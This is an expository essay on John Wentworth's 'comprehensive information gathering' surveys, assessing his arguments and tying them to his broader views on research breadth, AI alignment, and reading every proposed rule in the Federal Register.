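# John Wentworth's Case for Surveying a Whole Field

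## What the exercises are

Comprehensive information gathering is the practice of going through the whole of a large, bounded body of material, mostly at a glance, to learn what it contains. The name comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent alignment researcher focused on formalizing abstraction. Wentworth described the practice in *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a short post dated 15 February 2020 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and making decisions better. The post does not mention AI. In it, Wentworth looks back over several years of teaching himself and picks out three exercises, called "surveys" here, that he counts among the most durably valuable he has done.

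Wentworth uses the term "unknown unknowns" for things missing from a person's picture of the world that the person does not know are missing. Someone who wonders who runs the power grid has an ordinary gap and can search for the answer online, but someone who has never heard of a telephone company's "central office" can't look it up until they come across the term. A survey introduces people to a great many terms they can then search for.

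A gears-level model describes a system's parts and how they act on each other, rather than just recording how the system behaves. The term goes back to *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017), which describes a closed box with a gear showing at each end. To work out which way the right-hand gear will go when someone turns the left-hand one, a person has to see the gears in between. That person can also work out the answer again after forgetting it. Valentine uses this ability as one test of a model, along with how much else one could infer if the model turned out to be false, and how incoherent it is to imagine one variable changing while the model stays accurate. Wentworth's definition, quoted on LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page, is that such a model makes predictions about the inside of the system that could fail even if every prediction about its outward behavior came true.

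Most of what a survey yields is not of this kind. A person who forgets that the field of microfluidics exists cannot rederive that fact from anything else. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, published three months before the post on surveys, Wentworth (2019) compared gears-level work with "black-box" methods, which vary the inputs to a system and observe the outputs. A car-loan company that tests hundreds of advertisements against each other finds out which one works best. If it studies credit records instead, it learns who its customers are and may hit on an idea that nobody had thought of testing. Wentworth concluded that black-box methods need few resources but cannot find unknown unknowns, while gears need more at the start and stay useful. He later praised surveys in similar terms, as a one-time effort with lasting value, though they yield a different sort of knowledge.

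### The three exercises

The most recent exercise concerned physical capital, the machines, buildings and other physical things that economists call "capital goods". Savings reach these goods through banks, funds and companies that own shares of other companies, and Wentworth wanted an intuitive sense of where the money ends up. He took financial data on about 7,000 US publicly traded companies from Quantopian, an online service for investors, and sorted the companies by non-financial assets, which are roughly what they own apart from cash, shares, loans and other claims on somebody else. The top 100 held about half of the total. He went through their annual reports to see what capital assets each had, searched for pictures and maps of where the assets were, and read up on anything he had not heard of.

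The sorting step makes the exercise feasible. The top 100 of the 7,000 companies accounted for 1.4% of the reports but half of the assets, whereas 100 companies drawn at random would on average have covered 1.4% of the assets. The other half was spread across the remaining 6,900 reports. The measure is a little loose for the purpose, since a company's non-financial assets can include patents and goodwill as well as buildings, and the data leave out private companies, governments and households.

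Wentworth then looked into the companies in more detail. He asked what a central office is (the building where a phone company's lines meet its switching equipment) and why AT&T had $90 billion worth of them. He asked where the main US oil basins are and what goes into drilling a well, who runs the power plants and the grid in different parts of the country, and why General Electric owned so many airplanes. He also asked how telephone, cable, satellite and cell networks differ technically and how those differences affect the capital each requires. This is a gears-level question because it ties the cost of a network to how the network works. The exercise therefore covers 100 companies in fair depth and 7,000 only shallowly, with one number and a place in a ranking for each. Wentworth does not say how many hours it took. A reader noted in a review under the post that Quantopian had shut down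 by November 2020, so anyone repeating the exercise needs another source of data.

For the survey of *Nature*, which publishes research from across the sciences, Wentworth went through five years of archives without ranking anything. He read every title, and read the abstract when something sounded new or interesting. He searched for an unfamiliar acronym only after it had come up a few times, so that he didn't spend time on terms that were rarely used. The survey took "maybe a week of evenings after work."

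Wentworth's pace can only be estimated. *Nature* publishes a little over 850 research papers a year, or about 4,250 in five years. If a week of evenings means five to seven evenings of three hours each, he had 15 to 21 hours, or roughly 13 to 18 seconds per title, including abstracts and searches. If he spent a minute on the abstract of one paper in ten, he had 7 to 12 seconds left for each title, including any searches. The length of the evenings and the share of abstracts are guesses. The journal also publishes some 3,000 news, opinion and analysis pieces a year, and if he read those headlines too, he averaged three or four seconds an item. On any of these assumptions, he had no time to read the papers.

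Wentworth reports that by the end he could at least place the large majority of articles in context. He gives the example of the title "Novel tau filament fold in corticobasal degeneration," which he guesses is about a neurodegenerative disease involving protein aggregates, probably Alzheimer's. He is right about the kind of disease, but corticobasal degeneration is a separate and much rarer disorder than Alzheimer's, though clumps of the protein tau occur in both. He adds that he can generally follow conversations in a number of fields at the level of a typical conference talk, and can ask people he meets about their research without embarrassing himself. These are his own impressions, and he did not test himself before and after.

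The oldest and quickest exercise is for college students and takes a few hours. Wentworth recommends reading the entire course catalogue, looking for anything one has never heard of, and marking whatever sounds interesting. He went to a small college specializing in science and engineering, and suggests that people at a very large university, at one with few courses in those subjects, or at no college might read the catalogue of MIT or Caltech instead. He names microfluidics (the handling of liquids in very narrow channels), underactuated robotics (robots with fewer motors than ways of moving), recursive macroeconomics and origami algorithms as subjects a reader might find. Unlike reading five years of *Nature*, this survey also helps with a particular decision, because the student has courses to choose.

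### The procedure they share

Wentworth does not set out a general method. A reader who tried to extract one in the comments arrived at two steps, getting in front of you what is out there and then looking at the parts you do not know, and Wentworth replied that this sounded right. A somewhat finer description fits all three exercises:

1. Choose a bounded set that someone else has compiled.
2. Cover all of it, or the largest part of it by a stated measure.
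3. Look up what is unfamiliar, by a rule that suits the density of the material.
4. Stop at recognition, the point at which one can say what sort of thing an item is and what it bears on.

The rule for when to look up a term varies most between the exercises. A student can search for every unfamiliar term in a course catalogue, but *Nature* has far too many, so its reader waits for an acronym to recur before looking it up. The capital exercise goes somewhat against the rule of stopping at recognition, since a person who has compared the capital needs of four kinds of network has done more than recognize them. But Wentworth did this only for the companies at the top of the ranking, and he went on to the next report without trying to master telecommunications.

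The procedure distinguishes a survey from more familiar ways of reading. A textbook's author has already decided what matters and in what order, and a student who works through it should gain a skill, such as being able to solve the problems at the end of each chapter. Reading a survey's catalogue doesn't teach anyone to solve problems in microfluidics. A literature review starts from a question, and the reviewer discards whatever has no bearing on it, whereas much of the point of a survey is to see material that has no bearing on any present question. In a deep dive, a person studies one item until it makes sense. Random browsing feels most like a survey, because both are quick and neither needs a question, but a person who browses never finishes and so doesn't know how much remains unseen or what kind of thing it is.

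A harder case is a person who reads 100 articles picked by a recommendation system. The number is fixed, the reader didn't compile the list, and the reader finishes it. It is still not a survey, because nobody can say what set the articles make up, or by what measure they are the largest part of one. Such systems also commonly choose articles based on what the reader clicked on before, so a subject the reader has never touched is unlikely to appear. Reading a site's 100 most-read articles of the year would count, because the list is the same for every visitor and readership is the stated measure. The definition therefore needs a further condition, that the contents of the set must not depend on the tastes of the person going through it.

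That condition leaves a fair amount of room for taste. Wentworth chose *Nature* over other journals, and its editors had already chosen what to publish, though their selection was the same for every subscriber. But within the five years, he saw every title whether or not it appealed to him, and his taste affected only which abstracts he opened.

### Two exercises on the to-do list

Wentworth closes with two surveys he had not yet done. One was to read all of the *CIA World Factbook*, the US Central Intelligence Agency's reference work on the countries of the world, which he noted was available on paper for $11. It suits the procedure well. According to Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook* (2026), the book gave two or three pages to each of 258 countries, dependencies and similar territories. That is 516 to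 774 pages, or roughly 17 to 26 hours at two minutes a page, which is close to the estimate for *Nature*. The agency discontinued the *Factbook* on 4 February 2026, according to the Nebraska Library Commission's *R.I.P to the World Factbook* (2026), so anyone doing the exercise now needs an old copy, and its figures will become more out of date.

The other plan was to go through all the known functions of the genes in a minimal organism, a cell with close to the smallest set of genes that can keep it alive. Unlike the subjects in a course catalogue, these genes work together as one system and are enough to run a living cell. A person who had gone through all of them would have something like a parts list for that cell. A gears-level model would also need to explain how the parts act on each other, but a parts list is much closer to one than a list of journal titles is. Biologists have not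 worked out what every such gene does, so the survey would also produce a useful list of genes whose functions are still unknown.

### Two common misreadings

The exercises in Wentworth's 2020 post use company data and annual reports, a journal, course catalogues, a reference book and a genome. Summaries of the post sometimes add the advice to read through a list on Wikipedia, but exercises built on Wikipedia come from later posts. The confusion may have arisen because they fit the procedure well enough.

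Wentworth does not say that a survey must come before deep study, though surveying first can be sensible, as when a student looks through the catalogue before signing up for courses. His own history does not support such a rule either. He read *Nature* in the evenings after work, and he did the capital exercise later still, when he already had a technical education.

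## The reasons for surveying, and how well they hold

Wentworth gives several reasons for surveying in *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering*. Surveys reveal unknown unknowns, offer a brief look at many fields where a person still has a lot to learn, and show roughly where other people put money and effort. Their biases probably differ from those of everyday reading, and he adds that they are fun for curious people. He says the most important reason is that each survey took him a single effort and has had lasting value. He gives each reason only a sentence or two, and most depend on conditions he does not discuss.

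### Unknown unknowns

Wentworth compares not surveying to drawing a city map from indoors with the shades down. The comparison fits facts that nobody can work out by thinking, such as the existence of central offices. Someone who goes through a whole body of material will find more such facts than someone who reads whatever they happen to see.

The person also has to notice that a term is unfamiliar. This is easy with an acronym, but "central office" sounds like a headquarters, so a hurried reader could pass over it without realizing there was anything to look up. A survey done at a few seconds per title will mostly turn up the unknown unknowns that have strange names.

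A more serious objection is that most of what people don't know will never affect anything they do, and a survey doesn't pick out the part that will. Wentworth described a more selective method in a reply to a reader of a later post. His example was an app whose daily sign-ups looked random. If users decide independently whether to sign up, the daily count should vary by roughly the square root of its average, so an app averaging 400 sign-ups a day (a made-up figure) would typically be about 20 above or below that. The real count varied far more, which meant something was affecting many users at once. The cause was overloaded servers, and sign-ups improved once the company added more.

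This method finds only unknowns that matter to the problem at hand. But it requires a problem and a prediction to compare with the data. A student deciding what to study has neither, so the course catalogue is a better place for them to start.

### The first hours in a field

Studying a field tends to have decreasing marginal returns, with each hour teaching less than the one before. Wentworth's example is that a first class in physics or computer science teaches much more than an eighth. Someone who surveys many fields learns the early lessons of each instead of the later lessons of one.

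This formula and its numbers are not Wentworth's, but they illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that *h* hours in a field are worth ln(1 + *h*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each hour adds less than the one before. After 200 hours in one field, another 20 hours there add ln(221) − ln(201), or about 0.095. One hour in each of 20 new fields adds 20 × ln(2), or about 13.9, nearly 150 times as much.

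The result depends on the first hour being worth something. If a field instead yielded nothing before the tenth hour and then followed the same curve, with *h* hours worth ln(*h* − 9), the 20 single hours would yield nothing.

| Use of the 20 hours | Gain if every hour counts | Gain if a field yields nothing before the tenth hour |
|---|---|---|
| The field already studied for 200 hours | 0.095 | 0.100 |
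| One new field | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| Five new fields, four hours each | 8.05 | 0 |
| Twenty new fields, one hour each | 13.9 | 0 |

On either assumption, studying one new field is worth far more than studying more of the old one. Decreasing returns are a good reason to try something new, but whether to spread the hours thinly across many fields depends on how valuable the first few hours in each are. Wentworth's example doesn't settle this, because a first physics class takes a student about a hundred hours, and he spent a few seconds on most *Nature* titles. The formula also treats knowledge of every field as equally valuable to everyone, which a specialist would dispute.

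There is some evidence that thresholds exist. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, gave 3,534 high school students a test of background knowledge about ecology, followed by a reading test on the same subject. Below a threshold score on the first test, students who knew more understood the reading only slightly better (a coefficient of 0.18), while above it the relationship was strong (0.81). The threshold was about 59% correct, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*. The study compared different students at one time, so it doesn't show how many hours a person needs to reach the threshold. Other subjects may not have a threshold.

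One part of the knowledge test is more encouraging for surveys. Students had to decide which of 44 words were related to ecosystems, and picking out "habitat" and "species" was more strongly linked with comprehension than picking out "bioremediation" or "fauna". Wentworth's rule of waiting for an acronym to recur also favors a field's core vocabulary. Still, students who know the core words presumably know much else about ecology, so learning the words alone might not help.

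Recognition alone is useful when the next step takes little effort and can wait. Someone who recognizes the word "microfluidics" can sign up for the course or ask a colleague about it, and then needs to get past the threshold only in the few fields that turn out to matter. Recognition is much less useful to someone who has to act on it immediately. Wentworth's slightly wrong guess about the tau paper would still have been good enough for deciding whom to ask, but not for treating a patient.

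### Other people's effort, and biased sources

Wentworth says that surveys give a very rough sense of how much effort other people put into different areas. This assumes that a topic's share of the material resembles its share of the effort. The assumption holds fairly well for the capital exercise, which measures assets in dollars. But a balance sheet can include assets acquired decades ago, and new investment may be going elsewhere. *Nature* is a weaker guide because its editors select papers for their interest, and a title doesn't show whether three people or three hundred did the work.

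Nor does a person need to read everything to estimate a share. If a topic accounts for a tenth of the 4,250 or so research papers in five years of *Nature*, a random sample of 400 will usually put its share within three percentage points of the right figure, for about a tenth of the work. The same sample is poor at finding rare topics: if only four papers deal with a subject, it will miss all four about two times in three. Reading every title is therefore worthwhile mainly for finding unknown unknowns, and adds little to the picture of where research effort goes. (Companies are different, because so few of them own so much that a random sample would probably miss most of the assets.)

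Wentworth accepts that surveys have biases, but says these are probably different from the ones people run into naturally, and systematic enough to guess at. A reader of *Nature*, for instance, can guess that striking results are overrepresented and failed experiments are rare. Correcting for a bias is harder than guessing its direction, as a story Wentworth retold a week later shows. In the story, American commanders during the Second World War wanted to add armor where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to put it where the holes were fewest, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

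Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found a "solid germ of truth" in the story but very little evidence for the best parts. Wald did work on this bias, as his colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed, but his surviving memoranda contain no advice to the military on what to do. They do show what is needed to correct for the bias. In an example Casselman works through, 400 planes set out and 380 return, 320 of them without a hit. If enemy fire downed all the missing planes and every hit was equally dangerous, these figures and the number of hits on each of the other 60 planes imply that a plane had about an 85% chance of surviving each hit. The calculation is possible only because Wald knew how many planes were missing, but a reader of *Nature* doesn't know how many papers the editors turned down or how many experiments nobody wrote up.

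### Lasting value

The evidence that surveys have lasting value is Wentworth's own report. He mentions conversations he can now follow and titles he can place, but no decision or discovery that came out of a survey. He also chose these exercises in hindsight because their value had lasted, so we can't learn from the post how often such an exercise wastes time. The capital exercise was the most recent, so he had had the least time to find out whether its value would last.

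How long a survey stays useful probably depends on the kind of knowledge it provides. The definition of a central office will stay accurate for a long time, but knowledge of which company owns what will go out of date as companies buy and sell assets. People also forget things they don't use. Some surveys may need repeating, which would make them less worthwhile than Wentworth suggests.

### Cheap data and scarce theory

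On 21 February 2020, six days after the post on surveys, Wentworth published an economic argument for them in *Theory and Data as Constraints*. The argument distinguishes taut constraints, which currently limit output, from slack ones, which can be relaxed without changing it. If a bakery has ten ovens but only enough flour for two, flour is the taut constraint and oven space is slack, so buying an eleventh oven will not produce more bread.

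Wentworth treats data and theory as two constraints on producing useful insights. By "theory" he means background knowledge, interpretation and model-building. In the Wald story, most of the effort went into the data, because people had to examine hundreds of planes, add up the results by hand and send them to New York. Wentworth supposes that the theory took Wald a day at most. The real Wald probably spent longer, since he wrote eight highly technical memoranda, but the data may still have taken more effort.

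The internet then made data very easy to share, so Wentworth expects theory to be the taut constraint much more often. Biologists have enormous amounts of data on genes and proteins, but in his view they have had underwhelming success in turning it into cures. He wrote that he would bet all the data needed in principle to find a cure for Alzheimer's was already online. He also points to data science, which appeared about a decade after the internet took off, when companies had large amounts of data and didn't know what to do with it.

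He concludes from this that comprehensive overviews are a promising and largely untried use of cheap data. He suggests reading the Wikipedia page of every country on Earth, along with versions of the capital and *Nature* exercises. When a reader asked why so few people do these exercises if they are so cheap and useful, Wentworth gave a similar answer. He said that they would have cost far more before the internet, that people have not had long to learn to use the internet well, and that he expected the practice to become more popular.

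This explanation works best for the capital exercise. Ranking 7,000 companies and finding reports, maps and pictures for the top 100 would have been a big job in 1980. But libraries had back issues of *Nature* then, and colleges printed their course catalogues. A student could have surveyed either in about as many hours as it takes today, so the difficulty of getting data can't be the whole reason so few people do such surveys. Another reader suggested that most people are not intellectuals, or are more inclined to specialize than to collect information.

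The economic argument also has a gap. If data is slack, then by definition more of it should change nothing, yet Wentworth advises consuming a lot of it. This advice makes sense only if a survey produces theory. It can by his definition, since he counts background knowledge as part of theory, and a person who has gone through five years of *Nature* has more background knowledge than before. But then the case for surveying depends on how much of that knowledge a person retains from a quick look, and the abundance of data doesn't affect that.

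A reader made the related point that data may be free, but consuming it still takes most people a lot of time. Time to read would then be a third constraint, and the internet has done little to relax it. Wentworth replied but did not dispute this. The best answer is probably that the catalogue and *Nature* surveys were short enough not to take too much time.

### Expertise that money cannot buy

Wentworth argues that when theory is scarce, a company or a government can't reliably get it by hiring people who have it, because a buyer who can't recognize good theory can't tell what to pay for. The commanders in the Wald story didn't know they were making a mistake, so they had no reason to look for an expert. Fortunately, Wald was cheap to consult. When experts are expensive, people consult them only if the need is obvious, and continue to make mistakes because of unknown unknowns.

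Wentworth returned to the argument in November 2020 in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He wrote that even if somebody knew how to produce a cure for cancer for a billion dollars, Jeff Bezos could not buy it, because he could not tell that person from the thousands who claim to know and are wrong. As a remedy, *Theory and Data as Constraints* recommends studying how to build gears-level models and absorbing background knowledge in many areas, which leaves fewer unknown unknowns and provides more ways to recognize an expert.

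A survey, however, suits the commanders' problem much better than Bezos's. An officer who had once gone through a list of topics in statistics might have remembered that missing data can mislead, and thought of asking a statistician. Bezos already knows that he needs cancer researchers. Knowing what sort of thing a term refers to won't help him much in choosing between them, since every candidate knows the terms better than he does. To judge their claims, he would have to study the subject in some depth.

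### Too many topics, and data that looks like noise

One reader of the post on surveys found it remarkable how quickly someone can go through all the political and military leaders of an obscure country in a particular era. Another asked why anyone should pick that country and era, since covering every country for the whole twentieth century would take far longer. If each country took a four-hour afternoon, 200 countries would take 800 hours, or 20 full working weeks, for a single era.

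The first reader replied that patterns start to emerge. Someone reading about the federalization of Chinese law may find that it resembles German unification with a few key differences. Large modern countries have set up their legal systems in only a few major ways, with rare exceptions such as the Ottoman system. The reply is fair for subjects that are variations on a few types, though spotting a real parallel between two legal systems takes more than a glance at each. A simpler solution is to look at everything in less detail, as a reader of the *CIA World Factbook* would.

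Readers of *Theory and Data as Constraints* raised a different difficulty. Wentworth had once observed that things people don't understand look random to them, not mysterious. If so, a person without a theory may read a great deal and see only noise. Wentworth answered that between seeing data and having a gears-level model of it comes mapping, which means organizing the data and noticing patterns in it. He took this from an old exhibit at Epcot, the Disney theme park, which divided progress into seeing, mapping, understanding, belief and action. One reader agreed, but added that people need some theory even to sort data into piles.

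In the exercises, people can borrow that first bit of theory from whoever compiled the material. Accountants had already separated financial assets from other kinds before Wentworth ranked his companies, and colleges usually arrange their courses by department. Borrowed categories are enough to start with, although it's easy to miss a subject that falls between two departments. The *Nature* exercise has no obvious mapping step, as Wentworth doesn't mention taking notes or listing fields. Someone who reads thousands of titles without taking notes may not get much further than seeing.

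### Overconfidence

People who can place most titles in context may also overestimate their understanding and be slower to consult an expert. Psychologists have studied overconfidence in beginners, though not in people surveying a field. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran four studies in which people learned by trial and error, for example to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The beginners were not overconfident at the start, but after a few learning experiences their confidence far exceeded their performance. The researchers attributed this to error-filled theories formed on very little evidence. Confidence leveled off for a while as later trials corrected those theories, then began to rise again.

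A second set of experiments is closer to what a survey does. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) asked students how familiar they were with finance terms, including some the researchers had made up. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with the made-up terms than students from a control class. The effect also appeared with a class on psychology and law, where it was still present two years later, and when the researchers randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on another topic. Part of their explanation is that a basic grasp of a subject lets people find a plausible but wrong meaning for a term they don't know. Guessing what an unfamiliar title is about draws on much the same ability. Wentworth qualified his guess about tau with "probably" and a question mark, which is some protection.

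Other evidence suggests that reading an introductory text doesn't make people more overconfident. In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) had people read 1,141 words about natural selection, or about comets as a control. The text on natural selection raised readers' confidence in their knowledge of the subject by about 13 points out of 100, but it also raised their test scores. In the second experiment, both groups were overconfident. Confidence exceeded performance by 16.6 points among people who had read about natural selection and by 13.7 among those who had read about comets, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

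Withall and colleagues also tried to reduce the overconfidence. Warning people that the topic was complex made no difference. Telling people their score on a test they had taken before reading cut the gap from 15.3 points to 3.8. The gap hardly changed for people who received no score. Wentworth's exercises include no such test, though one would be easy to add. A friend could mix invented titles into a list of real ones, and the person could mark the ones that seem familiar.

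None of these experiments tested a survey. In each, people were taught one subject, usually with explanations, whereas a survey covers many subjects and explains almost nothing. A survey could well have the opposite effect, since a student who reads a whole course catalogue sees many subjects they have never studied.

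## Surveys and research on problems nobody understands

The reasons given so far would apply to almost anyone with a week of free evenings. Wentworth's *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, published in April 2021, fourteen months after the post on surveys, describes a kind of researcher who should benefit more than most from wide knowledge. It doesn't mention the survey exercises, but it explains why he thinks breadth matters in research.

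### Where specialists get stuck

People basically understand how to build bridges, treat infections and run cell networks. Such problems may need many specialists, but enough money and labor will reliably solve them. People basically don't understand how to build a fusion power plant, cure cancer or explain why the value of money fluctuates. Wentworth thinks that solving a problem like these probably takes a new paradigm, meaning a new set of shared questions and methods. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

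1. If a field's existing techniques could reliably solve a problem, people would already understand it. The techniques must therefore fall short on any problem nobody understands.
2. Someone who learns only those techniques has no advantage over the specialists who are already stuck.
3. An advantage has to come from skills learned elsewhere that still work in the new field.
4. The skills that carry over are general ones, such as noticing patterns and bottlenecks, building models and learning from experiments. They are much the same from one such problem to the next.
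5. A person can therefore specialize in problems nobody understands, whatever field they belong to.

The argument establishes that specialist knowledge isn't enough, but not that a person can do without it. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (June 2021), Wentworth accepted that these problems may require some specialist knowledge, but said it is never what limits progress, because otherwise the specialists could already solve them. That is true of the specialists. In the terms of his bakery argument, knowledge of plasmas is a slack constraint for a plasma physicist who is stuck on fusion, but it could easily be a taut one for an outsider who knows a lot of statistics and no plasma physics. The missing idea could also still come from a specialist who studies plasmas for another ten years. The argument makes a better case for physicists learning some other subjects than for outsiders skipping the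 physics.

Wentworth is also selective about which subjects he considers general. He thinks abstract algebra and topology add little to most problems in practice, and prefers probability, programming, control theory, microeconomics and linear algebra, among others. Each of these takes at least a course to learn. He adds that a student who reads a whole course catalogue will still miss many of the most useful skills, because they aren't explicitly listed.

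He suggests finding such skills by keeping 10 or 20 unsolved problems in mind and favoring techniques that are relevant to several of them. His own list included fusion, aging, artificial general intelligence (AGI), factoring large integers and genetically engineering a dragon, and he chose most of his college classes because they seemed likely to help with at least one. Such a list would also partly answer the objection that surveys don't pick out the unknown unknowns that matter, since a reader with ten problems in mind can at least ask whether a strange new term is relevant to any of them.

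### What a quick pass can teach

Wentworth lists six uses for the subjects a person might formally study. He says the effort required depends on the use, but specifies how much for only three.

| Use of study | Wentworth's example | Effort he says it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill or tool to use directly | Programming classes | In-depth practice |
| Learning the gears of a system | Physiology for doctors | Not stated |
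| Making rough estimates and finding bottlenecks | Introductory fluid mechanics | A quick pass with the right background, more without it |
| Finding unknown unknowns | Introductory statistics | A quick first pass |
| Learning a field's jargon and common assumptions | Much of law school | Not stated |
| Telling experts from non-experts | Programming, for people who won't be programmers | Not stated |

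Surveys fit the row on unknown unknowns best. But Wentworth's example there is a whole introductory course, which is "quick" only compared with a degree. A statistics course teaches students about pitfalls they wouldn't have thought to check for and explains why they are pitfalls. Someone who reads only the course description learns that the subject exists and perhaps the names of a few methods.

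Learning the gears of a system almost certainly takes practice, since Wentworth's suggested exercises include diagnosing a malfunction and choosing the next test. Jargon is somewhere in between on the need for practice. He suggests copying abstracts from real papers and putting them into plain language, or explaining why the result matters. Both exercises would fit easily into a survey of *Nature*, though they would slow it down a lot. Five minutes on one abstract in ten would add about 35 hours, more than his whole survey probably took. Wentworth cautions that he made little use of such exercises himself. He designed them to imitate what he had done naturally while working on hard problems, and expects them to build similar skills faster.

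### Noticing which method applies

The best support for shallow knowledge in the April 2021 post comes from a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of various colors, and the player has to find a group of one or more cards in which every color appears an even number of times. Suppose there are four cards:

| | Card A | Card B | Card C | Card D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
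| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 means the card has a dot of that color. The variables *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each equal 1 if the player picks the matching card and 0 if not. The number of red dots is even if *a* + *c* + *d* is even, the number of blue dots if *a* + *b* + *d* is even, and the number of green dots if *b* + *c* + *d* is even. Adding the red and blue conditions cancels *a* and *d* and leaves *b* + *c* even, so the player must take both B and C or neither. The green condition then rules out D, and the red condition means the player must take both A and C or neither. The answer is A, B and C.

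This is row reduction, a standard method in linear algebra, done with only the numbers 0 and 1. In mathematical terms, the player is looking for the table's nullspace. With 30 cards and 20 colors, row reduction takes fewer than 12,000 small additions, while trying every combination of cards would mean checking more than a billion groups. Anyone comfortable with linear algebra can carry out the method. Wentworth argues that the slow step is noticing that a game about colored dots is a linear algebra problem. He concludes that people often don't need to be good at a technique, because they can look it up once they notice that it applies.

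The Proset example supports surveys less than it seems to, because it involves a different kind of noticing. A survey teaches a person roughly what a name such as "microfluidics" refers to, whereas a Proset player has to recognize which method fits an unlabeled situation. Wentworth credits this ability to practice. When he first studied linear algebra, he tried to use it to beat the financial markets, then spent quite some time trying to factor integers with it. Someone who had only read the word "nullspace" in a catalogue would be unlikely to think of it during a card game. Proset is also a toy problem that existing mathematics solves easily, so it illustrates the noticing step but doesn't test whether generalists do better on problems nobody has solved.

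### Where AI alignment comes in

The April 2021 post lists neural networks among the things people don't understand, but doesn't mention alignment. Wentworth made the connection in *The Apprentice Experiment*, where he called alignment a particularly difficult problem of this kind, especially because it lacks good feedback loops. Researchers have trouble telling whether an idea has brought them closer to a solution.

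His research plan from later in 2021, *The Plan*, starts from the same view. He wrote that researchers were "fundamentally confused about agency and alignment", agency being whatever makes something pursue goals. Unlike engineers launching a satellite, he wrote, they did not know which questions to ask, which approximations would work or what they could safely ignore. He expected the field to have a workable paradigm in about five years. In the latest yearly version, *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still describes the search for the next step as wide open.

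Most of that research concerns natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarizing a system suit any observer. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, help predict what the gas will do. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person. Wentworth hopes that a theory of such summaries will let researchers find human-understandable concepts inside an AI system and direct the system toward a good concept.

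Neither version of the plan mentions surveys, so their link to his alignment work is indirect. He believes that nobody understands alignment and that wide knowledge helps with such problems, and surveys provide some of that knowledge. His research does draw on many fields, since *The Plan* calls for a theory of agents that covers bacteria, markets and organizations as well as neural networks, and for checking it against data from biology and economics. But checking the theory against a bacterium requires much more knowledge of biology than recognizing the titles of papers does.

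### The 2021 apprenticeship

In 2021, Wentworth tried to train an apprentice, Aysajan, in this kind of research. Aysajan taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. He had posted on LessWrong asking whether anyone doing interesting work would take him on.

Wentworth had two main reasons for training a person rather than searching for one who already had the skills. First, the number of candidates an employer has to test rises exponentially with the number of skills required. If one person in ten had each skill, and the skills were unrelated, an employer would have to test about 100,000 candidates on average to find someone with five of them. Training time should rise only in proportion to the number of skills, provided that learning one doesn't make another harder. Second, he thought many research skills are hard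 to explain, and that people pick them up by working beside someone who has them.

Aysajan's first project in the program outside formal study was a survey. He was to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in the MIT or Caltech catalogue. The lists were also meant to help him choose the 10 to 20 hard problems that would drive his later projects. Most of those projects would not be about alignment, because Wentworth considered it a difficult area to practice in.

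Wentworth planned no measurements, writing that success would be obvious if the project went as well as he hoped. When a reader later asked how it had gone, he replied that he didn't think the practice loop on hard problems "ever really properly got going". He listed several mistakes. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom to choose problems, and now thought he should have assigned them at first. They had also covered a lot of technical material before practicing with prototypical examples, which means thinking of a typical concrete case when working with an abstract idea. Wentworth had realized only late that this skill was missing, and believed it greatly increases what a person gets from technical study.

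None of this is much evidence about surveys, because there was only one apprentice, he did many other things as well, and there was nobody to compare him with. Even if he had been very successful, it would have been hard to credit a few days of reading. In his account of what went wrong, Wentworth doesn't mention the catalogue or the lists, or say whether Aysajan finished them. He does say they spent too much time early on choosing problems, which the lists were meant to help with. That suggests doing this particular survey later, but it doesn't show what Aysajan learned from it.

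### Reading every proposed rule

In December 2023 Wentworth proposed a survey for a practical purpose. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* describes where he would start in AI governance, a field he didn't work in and was unlikely to join. One starting point was the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily record of proposed and final rules. He would read all the rule proposals and requests for public comment, pick out those relevant to AI or to the chips and cloud computing behind it, and submit comments arguing for the versions that would most reduce the risk of human extinction. He admitted that he didn't know what rules were coming, and finding out was a large part of the purpose. He would do this before approaching regulators in person or attempting ambitious legislation.

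Wentworth supported the idea with a case from outside AI. In a 2022 argument about portable air conditioners, he had read the US Department of Energy's explanation of a new efficiency standard. Manufacturers of single-hose models had complained that the first version would ruin their sales. The department replied by pointing to its revised test conditions, which were where the rule had become weaker. The new formula gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, which made single-hose models look much less inefficient. Wentworth took this to mean that a careful reader can find such weak points without much trouble. But he was reading one rule closely, during an argument about the product it covered. Someone skimming every rule in the *Register* could find this one and still miss how the tests were weighted.

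The proposal also differs from the 2020 exercises because it starts with a question. The reader covers everything but keeps only what bears on AI, much as a literature reviewer would. Wentworth suggested that language models could do much of the reading, which widens this difference. A person who receives only the entries a model has marked as relevant saves a lot of time but never sees the rest, and so won't come across a rule that matters for a reason nobody thought to include in the instructions.

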